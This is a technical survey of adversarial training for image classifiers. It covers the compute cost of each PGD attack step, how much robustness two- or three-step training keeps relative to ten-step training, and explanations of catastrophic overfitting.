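# Adversarial training with few, scheduled or adaptive attack steps

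## What does each attack step cost in adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, so that small deliberate changes to its input do not change its answer. Someone who knows an ordinary classifier can take a photograph it labels correctly, shift the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and get a wrong label, often with high confidence. An input changed in this way is called an *adversarial example*. For every batch of images, adversarial training searches for small changes, called perturbations, that fool the model in its current state, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels.

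Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated. However, it takes a lot of compute, because the search for adversarial examples proceeds in steps and must start again for every batch as the weights change. Standard recipes use seven to ten steps. Using one step takes the least compute but can fail outright. How much compute an intermediate number of steps can save depends first on how much each step takes, and the usual estimates of that are mostly too high.

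### How the attack finds a perturbation

The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers most often set ε to 8/255, that is, 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. All the images within that distance of an original make up its ε-ball. (Geometrically it is a box, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole of adversarial training as one nested problem, the min-max objective:

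$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss at that point instead of at the original image. If this worst-case loss were close to zero, no perturbation in the ball could fool the model. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so in practice training uses the perturbation found by a short search, called the *inner loop*.

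The shortest search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. If the loss were exactly linear inside the ball, changing every pixel by the full ε in that direction would be the best possible attack. FGSM was based on the hypothesis that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work. It worked on ordinary networks, and one classifier of the time misclassified 89.4% of the images that the method produced. The attack can fail when the loss curves within the ball, because the gradient at the original image is then a poor guide to the loss at the edge.

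Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the sign rule but takes smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient before each one. PGD-K, the version with K steps, starts from a random point in the ball. Each step moves every pixel by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the ball by clipping any pixel change larger than ε to that limit.

$$\delta^{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

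Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven attack steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. Four steps of that size can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball, and the other three let the attack correct its direction. Two steps would move the pixel only halfway, so an attack that short needs larger steps, and the gradient predicts the change in loss less reliably over a larger step.

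Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify training on the attacked copy. By the theorem, the gradient at a true inner maximum is a descent direction for the outer loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, and a short attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also observed that the attack's loss climbs quickly over the first few steps and then flattens, which is a good reason to suspect that some of the steps are unnecessary.

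### The K+1 rule

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradients of the loss. Each attack step needs one of each, and so does the weight update that follows the attack. Xu, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training*, conclude that an iteration of PGD training with K attack steps takes K+1 times as much computation as one of ordinary training, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives the same figure. If a forward and a backward pass together count as one pass, ordinary training takes 1 pass per batch, FGSM training 2, PGD-2 training 3, PGD-7 training 8 and PGD-10 training 11.

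Some papers shorten the factor of K + 1 to K. This hardly matters with ten steps, but with one step it implies that adversarial training takes no more compute than ordinary training, when it takes twice as much. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) states that an epoch of FGSM training (one run through the training set) is equivalent to two ordinary epochs.

The rule provides most of the case for attacks of intermediate length. Going from ten steps to two removes 8 of the 11 passes, or 73%. Going from two steps to one removes only one more pass, or 9% of the original total. Two or three steps therefore achieve most of the available saving, and the extra saving from dropping to one step is small compared with the risk it brings.

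The passes of one attack also have to run one after another, because each step starts from the perturbation the previous step produced. They add computation only during training, and a robust model classifies a new image with a single forward pass, like any other model.

### Measured time

Measured slowdowns are mostly smaller than K+1. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) timed ordinary and 10-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using two NVIDIA V100 processors, the same training settings and 155 epochs for both. A ResNet-50 convolutional network took 1.1 hours to train without attacks and 6.8 hours with them, which is 6.2 times as long. A WideResNet-28x10, which has many more channels per layer, took 2.2 and 14.7 hours, which is 6.7 times as long. With 10 attack steps, K+1 is 11.

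Other measurements allow the same comparison. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained a Wide ResNet 32-10 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed attacks of 1 to 40 steps on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fitted a straight line of 5.4 seconds per epoch plus 2.65 seconds for each attack step. Wong and colleagues give no time for ordinary training, but they do time Shafahi's "free" method. An epoch of that method can stand in for an ordinary one because it takes the image gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass, and so makes one pass per update.

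| Measurement | Attack steps | Without attack | With attack | Slowdown | K+1 | Cost of one step, in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 10 | 1.1 h | 6.8 h | 6.2 | 11 | 0.52 |
| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet-28x10 | 10 | 2.2 h | 14.7 h | 6.7 | 11 | 0.57 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 | 8 | 0.77 |
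| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | 10 | 5.4 s per epoch (fitted) | 32.3 s per epoch | 6.0 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 13.08 s per epoch ("free" method) | 104.94 s per epoch | 8.0 | 8 | 1.00 |

The last column is the slowdown minus one, divided by the number of steps. On CIFAR-100 it is the same for two steps as for seven, which suggests that training time rises linearly with the number of steps, as under the K+1 rule. But the rule seems to overestimate the increase, because a step usually takes less time than a full training pass.

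An attack step takes less compute than an ordinary training pass, mainly because its backward pass computes less. At each layer, a backward pass can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input and with respect to its weights, and each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A weight update needs both, but an attack step needs only the input gradient because the weights stay fixed while the perturbation changes. An ordinary training pass therefore takes about as much compute as 3 forward passes, and an attack step about as much as 2. PGD-10 training takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 forward passes' worth of compute. This equals about 7.7 ordinary training passes, rather than the 11 we would get by counting each attack step as a full training pass.

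Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made this count for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that many later methods build on. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss adds the usual loss on the clean image to a penalty, weighted by a parameter λ, for any change in the model's prediction when the attack perturbs that image. In the count by Bartoldson and colleagues, ten attack steps take 20 units, one forward pass on the clean images adds 1, and the two-term loss with its double-sized backward pass adds 6. The total is 27 units, nine times as much computation as ordinary training, and a software counter of arithmetic operations gave the same total.

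Counting arithmetic alone still gives a figure above the 6.2 and 6.7 that Gupta and colleagues measured. Overhead probably explains the rest of the gap. Loading the images, cropping and flipping them, and updating the weights happen once per batch however long the attack is, so they add time to ordinary training but not to the attack steps. This overhead should be a large share of the time on a small network with small batches, like the MNIST setup of Johnson and Rim, where a step takes only half as long as an ordinary pass.

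By contrast, the timings of Wong and colleagues follow the pass count almost exactly, at 1 to 1.9 to 8.0 for the "free" method, FGSM and PGD-7. The implementation may explain this, since a program that computes and discards the weight gradients at every attack step does a full pass each time. Across these measurements, an attack step takes between half as long as an ordinary pass and just as long. A pass count gives a fair first estimate that carries over between machines, but it doesn't replace a measured time.

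### Testing with a stronger attack than the one in training

Two accuracies describe the finished model. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, trained with seven attack steps, has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same radius for every attack, its robust accuracy is 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so every such figure is an upper limit on the true robustness, and a weak attack overestimates it more.

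The attack used in training is a particularly bad choice for testing, because the model may have learned to resist little else. Wong and colleagues used the term *catastrophic overfitting* for the extreme case, in which a model suddenly loses robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting its training attack. One of their FGSM runs on CIFAR-10, which started each attack from the unperturbed image, ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Under the same test, a random start with a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% robust accuracy, but a random start with a step of 16/255, twice the radius, again gave 0.00%. They suggest that the failing settings produce too narrow a range of perturbations, with few pixel changes between zero and the limit, and that the network fits itself to that range. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse.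 The term comes from one-step training, but its definition is not limited to it.

PGD with many steps detects this kind of collapse, but it has weaknesses, which Croce and Hein trace to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, leaving the attack with no gradient to follow even though adversarial examples exist nearby. They also found that the loss reached with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, so they call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of iterations.

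Their remedy, AutoAttack, is an ensemble of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the model's confidence. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

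Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. The model of Mądry and colleagues held up well, at 44.04%. A defence by Wang and Zhang had seemed about 20 points better than that model, with a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, but under AutoAttack it scored 26.93%, about 17 points worse. The choice of test attack can therefore reverse which of two training methods looks better. It also helps that AutoAttack needs no tuning, because nobody can favour a method, even by accident, by tuning the attack on it less carefully.

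### Retention and relative compute

Two ratios compare a method that reduces training compute with a *multi-step reference*, the same model trained with the full number of attack steps, usually 7 to 10. *Retention* is the method's robust accuracy divided by the reference's under the same test attack. *Relative compute* is the method's training compute divided by the reference's, counted in passes or measured in time.

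In an invented example, a reference network trained with PGD-10 reaches 50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 12 hours. The same network trained with PGD-2 for the same number of epochs reaches 46% after 4 hours. Retention is 46/50, or 92%. Relative compute is 3/11, or 27%, in passes, and 4/12, or 33%, in time. The two compute figures differ because an attack step in this example takes half as long as an ordinary pass, so the reference takes 6 units of time rather than 11, and the short attack takes 2 rather than 3. Pass counts therefore tend to slightly understate the relative training time of methods with few steps. Neither retention nor relative compute includes clean accuracy, which needs to be reported separately because a method can gain on clean images what it loses under attack.

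The ratios mean little unless the model, training length and test attack all match. A larger network is more robust under the same training method, so a method that uses less compute can seem to lose no robustness if it is tested on a larger network. Training length can distort comparisons of training time even more than the attack does. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, the original PGD-7 recipe took 4,966 minutes, while PGD-7 training on a different network with a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic took 69 minutes. This was 72 times faster with the same number of attack steps, whereas removing a seven-step attack altogether could make training at most 8 times faster.

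*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) addresses these problems by comparing fast methods under shared conditions, with one network per dataset, 100 epochs for every method and no extra training data. Retention still depends on the choice of reference. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark includes standard PGD training with and without weight averaging, which keeps a running mean of the weights and adds about 1% to the training time. The plain version scores 44.33% under AutoAttack and the averaged one 50.49%. The "free" method scores 44.34%, so its retention is 100% against the plain version and 88% against the averaged one. The test attack can also change whether a method beats the reference. A one-step method called LIET has a retention of 103% against the averaged version under 50-step PGD, but 99% under AutoAttack.

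## How much robustness does training with two or three attack steps keep?

PGD-2 training uses 27% as many passes as PGD-10 training and about 30% as much arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, it keeps roughly 90 to 97% of PGD-10's robust accuracy, and much of that variation comes from how the step size and starting point are combined. At twice that radius, it can lose almost all of its robustness, depending on the random seed.

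### What the second gradient adds

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full radius according to the gradient's sign. PGD-2 moves by half the radius, recomputes the gradient, and then moves by half the radius again. If the loss were linear inside the ε-ball, both gradients would be the same and the two attacks would end at the same point, so the second step can help only where the loss is curved.

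A toy image with two pixels makes this concrete. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels in brightness levels, with a radius of 8, and suppose that the change in the loss is

$$L(a,b) = 3a + b - 0.6\,ab$$

The gradient is (3 − 0.6b, 1 − 0.6a). On the clean image it equals (3, 1), so raising either pixel slightly raises the loss. FGSM raises both by 8, to (8, 8), where L = 24 + 8 − 38.4 = −6.4, which is lower than the loss on the clean image. The step overshoots because the product term, which is the curvature in this example, is larger at (8, 8) than the two linear terms combined. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (8, 8), the loss peaks after 3.3 levels and drops below its starting value after 6.7.

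PGD-2 with steps of 4 first reaches (4, 4). The gradient there is (0.6, −1.4), so raising the second pixel further would lower the loss. The second step moves the first pixel to 8 and the second back to 0, where the loss is 24.

| Attack | Path | Final change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 8 | (8, 8) | −6.4 |
| PGD-2, steps of 4 | (4, 4), (8, 0) | 24.0 |
| PGD-3, steps of 4 | (4, 4), (8, 0), (8, −4) | 39.2 |
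| PGD-10, steps of 2 | (2, 2), (4, 0), (6, −2), (8, −4), (8, −6), (8, −8), then no further change | 54.4 |

The highest loss in this ball is 54.4. PGD-2 finds less than half of that, so it is still a weak attack, but it no longer produces an example that is easier for the model than the original. A third step closes a good part of the remaining gap and takes 4 passes in total, or 36% of the 11 that PGD-10 takes. PGD-10 reaches the maximum in six steps, and its other four don't increase the loss.

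The example also shows that, if the attack starts from the clean image, two half steps move a pixel to the edge of the ball when its gradient has the same sign both times and return it to its original value when the sign flips. The second step thus undoes the change to pixels for which the first gradient was unreliable.

How far one step can go before it overshoots depends on the curvature. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive the best length for a single step on a quadratic loss:

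$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^{\top} H p}$$

Here g is the gradient at the starting point, p is the vector of its signs, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The formula applies when the loss curves downward along p. Otherwise a longer step is always better. In the toy example it gives 4/1.2, the 3.3 levels found above. FGSM overshoots whenever α* is smaller than ε, while a half step overshoots only when α* is smaller than ε/2, so adding a second step lets the attack tolerate about twice as much curvature before it overshoots.

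### The step size has to fit the starting point

At a radius of 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues use steps of 4/255 for PGD-2 and 2/255 for PGD-10. The two PGD-2 steps add up to exactly the radius, which leaves no extra distance for changing direction. The ten PGD-10 steps add up to 20/255, two and a half times the radius, so the attack can change direction several times and still reach the edge.

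The starting point matters far more with two steps than with ten. The usual PGD starts from a random point in the ball, so a pixel may begin on the wrong side. With a radius of 8/255, a pixel that starts at −6/255 and should go up reaches only +2/255 after two steps of 4/255. If the gradient signs agree at both steps, half of the pixels reach the edge and the average pixel ends at 6/255, three quarters of the way there. The model then trains against a noticeably smaller perturbation than the nominal radius.

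Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and five random seeds per setting. They tested with PGD of 50 steps and ten restarts:

| PGD-2 training at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random start, steps of ε/2 | 45.06 ± 0.44% |
| Random start, steps of ε | 48.07 ± 0.52% |
| Clean start, steps of ε/2 | 48.43 ± 0.40% |

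The difference of three points is about twice the gap between the best PGD-2 setting and PGD-10. FGSM with a random start scored 45.10% on the same test, so a second step of the wrong length gave no improvement over one-step training, even though two-step training needs three passes instead of two.

Unsuitable step sizes probably explain some of the poor reputation of short attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point to a PGD-3 baseline in *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) that had only 32.51% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own PGD-2 model scored 16 points higher on a stronger test. They give the baseline's step size as one likely reason for the gap. For example, three steps of 2/255 from the clean image would move each pixel by at most 6/255, which is short of an 8/255 limit.

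### Retention at the usual radius

Two controlled experiments compare models trained with PGD-2 and PGD-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, with two perturbation radii for each dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks with a cyclic learning rate for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, and averaged the results over five seeds. PGD-2 starts from the clean image and uses steps of ε/2, while PGD-10 uses steps of ε/5.

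| Dataset and radius | FGSM, random start | PGD-2 | PGD-10 | Retention of PGD-2 | Clean accuracy, PGD-2 | Clean accuracy, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 97% | 82.15% | 81.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 33.24 ± 0.52% | 30% | 68.65% | 60.28% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.00% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 52.08 ± 0.49% | 91% | 92.68% | 91.92% |
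| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 14.30 ± 13.34% | 38.32 ± 0.38% | 37% | 92.74% | 84.52% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD-2 keeps 97% of the robust accuracy of ten-step training, losing 1.6 points, and loses no clean accuracy. FGSM with a random start keeps 90%, so the second step closes about two thirds of the gap between one step and ten. The 97% is uncertain because Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, and the sampling error of a single accuracy near 50% is then also about 1.6 points. They also report no AutoAttack figures for PGD-2.

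On SVHN, the second attack step prevented robust accuracy from collapsing. At 8/255, both versions of FGSM fell to zero, while PGD-2 had 47.28% robust accuracy with very little variation between seeds.

Teymourian and colleagues cover more datasets and networks. Their figures are averages over three seeds, and robust accuracy in this selection is measured with AutoAttack. PathMNIST consists of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and TissueMNIST consists of greyscale images of kidney cells. They lowered the radius to 3/255 for TissueMNIST.

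| Dataset | Network | FGSM, random start | PGD-2 | PGD-10 | Retention of PGD-2 | Clean accuracy, PGD-2 | Clean accuracy, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 42.48% | 42.30% | 46.15% | 92% | 83.78% | 79.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.00% | 42.69% | 47.17% | 91% | 87.27% | 83.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 0.00% | 20.72% | 22.88% | 91% | 58.65% | 53.57% |
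| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 0.00% | 22.29% | 25.20% | 88% | 62.96% | 57.97% |
| PathMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 1.03% | 40.84% | 50.70% | 81% | 83.49% | 77.62% |
| PathMNIST | WideResNet-28 | 1.28% | 38.68% | 49.47% | 78% | 84.10% | 79.16% |
| TissueMNIST | PreActResNet-18 | 0.12% | 46.75% | 48.56% | 96% | 59.40% | 57.75% |

Retention on CIFAR-10 is lower here than the 97% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found, and the different test attack explains little of the gap. Under a ten-step PGD test, the first row would give 93% instead of 92%. The training setup is a more likely cause, because Teymourian and colleagues combine a random start with steps of ε/2, the weakest of the three settings above. With that setting, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own model would also have had a lower retention, 90%. PGD-2 has higher clean accuracy in all fifteen combinations of dataset and network for which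 both models exist, by 1.7 to 6.2 points, which also suggests a weak training attack. Part of the apparent loss of robustness is therefore due to a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, and a better-matched step size would probably recover some of the robustness.

PGD-2 retains less robustness on PathMNIST, between 78 and 88% on three of the four networks. Retention looks higher under a weaker test attack. For PreActResNet-18, it is 87% under ten-step PGD and 81% under AutoAttack, because switching to AutoAttack lowers the PGD-2 model's robust accuracy by 6.7 points and the PGD-10 model's by 3.8. Testing a PGD-2 model with PGD alone may therefore miss a real part of the lost robustness.

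The second step is useful as much for its reliability as for its average accuracy. On PreActResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start matches PGD-2. But this could not have been predicted, because the same recipe scored 14.15 ± 20.01% on a plain ResNet-18 and 27.49 ± 19.44% on SENet-18, a similar network that also learns how much weight to give each channel. These figures are consistent with three runs per network, of which two collapsed on ResNet-18 and one on SENet-18. PGD-2 did not collapse on any network or dataset in the comparison, and its standard deviation under AutoAttack never exceeded 1.1 points.

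Neither comparison measures how much robustness is kept on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which the savings would matter most. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained only one-step models there. At radii of 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM did not collapse and had 42.1% and 30.6% robust accuracy. A second step helps less at these radii because there is no collapse to prevent, so it can only make the attack somewhat stronger. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1% around the third epoch while plain FGSM stayed at 20.6%, the reverse of what usually happens on CIFAR-10. Each method was run only once, so this may be chance.

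On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Teymourian and colleagues did train PGD-2, though without a ten-step reference. At 8/255 on PreActResNet-18, it scored 14.79% under AutoAttack, against 14.95% for FGSM with a random start. On ResNet-18, PGD-2 scored 15.13% and FGSM 0.00%. As on CIFAR-10, the second step adds little robustness unless one-step training fails, in which case it provides nearly all of it.

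### Two steps can still collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results show catastrophic overfitting under two-step training at larger radii. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of PGD-2's accuracy across runs is larger than its mean. Accuracy cannot go below zero, so some runs must have ended at or near zero and others at perhaps 20 or 30 percent. The results on SVHN at 12/255 look the same. PGD-10 stayed within about half a point of its mean in both cases.

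Clean accuracy is also a misleading guide to robustness at these radii. At 16/255, the PGD-2 models averaged 68.65% on clean images, while the PGD-10 models averaged 60.28%. Someone who tuned training using clean accuracy and the two-step attack would therefore choose the broken models.

An average retention of 30% for a partly collapsed method does not mean that each PGD-2 run keeps 30% of the robustness. Keeping the best run is an option for someone with enough compute for several runs and a strong test at the end of each, but three PGD-2 runs take 9 passes per batch in total, compared with 11 for one PGD-10 run, so most of the saving is lost. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried stopping training early, when accuracy against a PGD attack on training images dropped. This often preserved some robustness in the methods that collapse, but it considerably reduced clean accuracy.

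Training with PGD-2 can also collapse without a larger radius. Qin, Martens and colleagues had already observed this in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 8/255, but they suggest that their cyclic learning rate may have prevented it, because such a short schedule acts much like early stopping. Their stable result with 30 epochs is therefore weak evidence that PGD-2 would stay stable over a hundred or more.

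Training with longer attacks has held up better, and PGD-10 training did not collapse in any setting of either comparison. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) report a worst-case accuracy of 46.18% on CIFAR-10 and 40.38% on SVHN for the method of Mądry and colleagues, counting an image as correct only if every attack on it failed. Cai, Du and colleagues consider these figures too low, but both are far above zero.

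More steps help most when their total length exceeds the perturbation radius ε. In the version of PGD that Cai and colleagues define, the attack starts from the clean image and takes k steps of size ε/k, so a pixel that changes direction even once can no longer reach the edge of the allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten steps add up to 2ε, which lets a pixel change direction and still reach the edge without extra computation.

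### Explanations of the collapse and what they predict for two steps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measure local linearity by *gradient alignment*, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A single attack step solves the inner problem well only when gradient alignment is high.

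Even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters collapsed around the sixth epoch when trained with FGSM at 10/255. Its accuracy under PGD dropped while its accuracy under FGSM rose. At the same time, gradient alignment fell sharply, ending at 0.12. Before training, the alignment of such a network lies between 0.7 and 1, so training produced the curvature. The cause was one of the four filters, which had turned into a Laplace filter in two of its colour channels. Such a filter responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies noise. A little random noise in the image then changed the gradient completely.

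If this explanation is right, PGD-2 should collapse only at a larger radius or with more curvature than FGSM, because its first gradient has to stay valid over half the radius instead of all of it. Consistent with this, PGD-2 becomes unreliable at a radius of 16/255, where a half step is 8/255 long, the same length as the FGSM step that already fails on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. The comparison is only rough, because a network trained at a larger radius has a different loss surface. The critical length also depends on the data, since plain FGSM collapsed on TissueMNIST with a step of only 3/255.

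A direct test is to force the gradients into line and see whether PGD-2 recovers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is random noise within the radius and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Dataset and radius | PGD-2 | PGD-2 with GradAlign | PGD-10 |
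|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.43% | 47.76% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 9.92% | 29.80% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 47.28% | 47.02% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 14.30% | 31.26% | 38.32% |

The penalty helps a great deal, but only at the radii where PGD-2 collapses. This is good evidence that the collapse of two-step training is the same phenomenon as the collapse of one-step training. At 16/255, the penalty raises retention from 30% to 90%. However, it needs gradients of gradients, and adding it to FGSM made ImageNet training about three times slower. Adding it to PGD-2 would use up much of the training time that the short attack saves.

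Like Wong and colleagues, Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the similarity of the training perturbations. They call the result *epsilon overfitting*, because the model learns to lower the loss at only one perturbation size. Their collapsed FGSM model, trained at 8/255, classified 91% of test images correctly when FGSM moved the pixels by 5/255, but only 38% when it moved them by 3/255 in the same direction.

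If epsilon overfitting causes the collapse, two steps are not obviously safe. When PGD-2 starts from the clean image and takes steps of ε/2, it can change each pixel only by −ε, 0 or +ε, and the result differs from the FGSM perturbation only where the gradient sign flips between steps. A random start would add more variety, so under this explanation it should protect PGD-2 at large radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion dropped random starts from their PGD training because they saw no improvement, but the comparison they tabulate is at 8/255, where PGD-2 does not collapse anyway. A handful of runs at 16/255 could test the prediction.

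The two accounts also differ on why random starts help FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a random start shortens the average perturbation. With a step of 10/255 and a radius of 8/255, its average Euclidean length is at most 89% of FGSM's. They also found that the linear approximation gets worse as this length grows, even when the largest pixel change stays the same. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. Teymourian and colleagues object that N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts with twice as much noise and does not clip the perturbation to the ball, avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations. This is a strong objection to size as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a role for curvature, since both groups agree that the loss becomes highly nonlinear when the collapse begins.

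Another explanation involves abnormal adversarial examples, which are attacked images with a lower loss than the originals, like the point (8, 8) in the toy example. Training on them seems to bend the loss surface further, which produces more of them. Two steps should slow this feedback, because the second gradient sends many of the misled pixels back. But the feedback is probably not the trigger. When Teymourian and colleagues followed one FGSM run batch by batch, gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3825. The share of abnormal examples rose only after that.

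Cai and colleagues offer the broadest explanation, that adversarial training with one strong attack from the start overfits to that attack and does not generalise. Taken alone, this predicts problems at any fixed number of steps. It does not explain why PGD-10 was stable in all of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's settings while PGD-2 failed only at the larger radii.

### Getting more out of the same few steps

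Some methods keep two or three full steps and add updates that take less compute. *You Only Propagate Once* updates the perturbation several times through the network's first layer for each full pass through all layers. It reached 38.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with three full passes, and 44.72% with five. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain PGD-2 model did better than both, reaching 48.43% under a stronger test, so it is worth tuning the step size of the simple method before adding to the method.

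The comparison with Qin and colleagues' local linearisation, which penalises departures from linearity inside the ball, is less clear-cut. Its two-step version had 44.50% robust accuracy under MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider this a significant deficit of three to four points relative to their PGD-2 and GradAlign models, since such an attack usually lowers robust accuracy by only about one point compared with PGD with restarts. But the model also had 90.46% clean accuracy, eight points more than PGD-2, partly because it was a larger network. The deficit may only reflect a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

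Another approach changes the direction of the steps. The sign function moves every pixel by the same amount, whether its gradient is large or almost zero. This is the best possible move when the loss is linear. But moving pixels with tiny gradients is expected to raise the loss only slightly, and if the loss is curved, the curvature can easily reverse that effect. Teymourian and colleagues use this argument to explain why ZeroGrad, a one-step method that leaves such pixels unchanged, can delay collapse.

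*Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective* (2020) arrived at the same idea by a detour. Its method, spectral PGD, transforms the image into frequencies, takes the gradient step there and transforms the result back. Spectral PGD fooled models more often than ordinary PGD in the first few steps, and training with it gave higher robust accuracy for the same number of steps. The frequencies turn out to be unnecessary. If D is an orthonormal transform, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, the gradient with respect to the frequencies is Dg, and a step along it becomes, back in pixels,

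$$D^{\top}(Dx + \alpha Dg) = x + \alpha g$$

The method changes PGD only by removing the sign function, which leaves an ordinary gradient step and adds no passes through the network.

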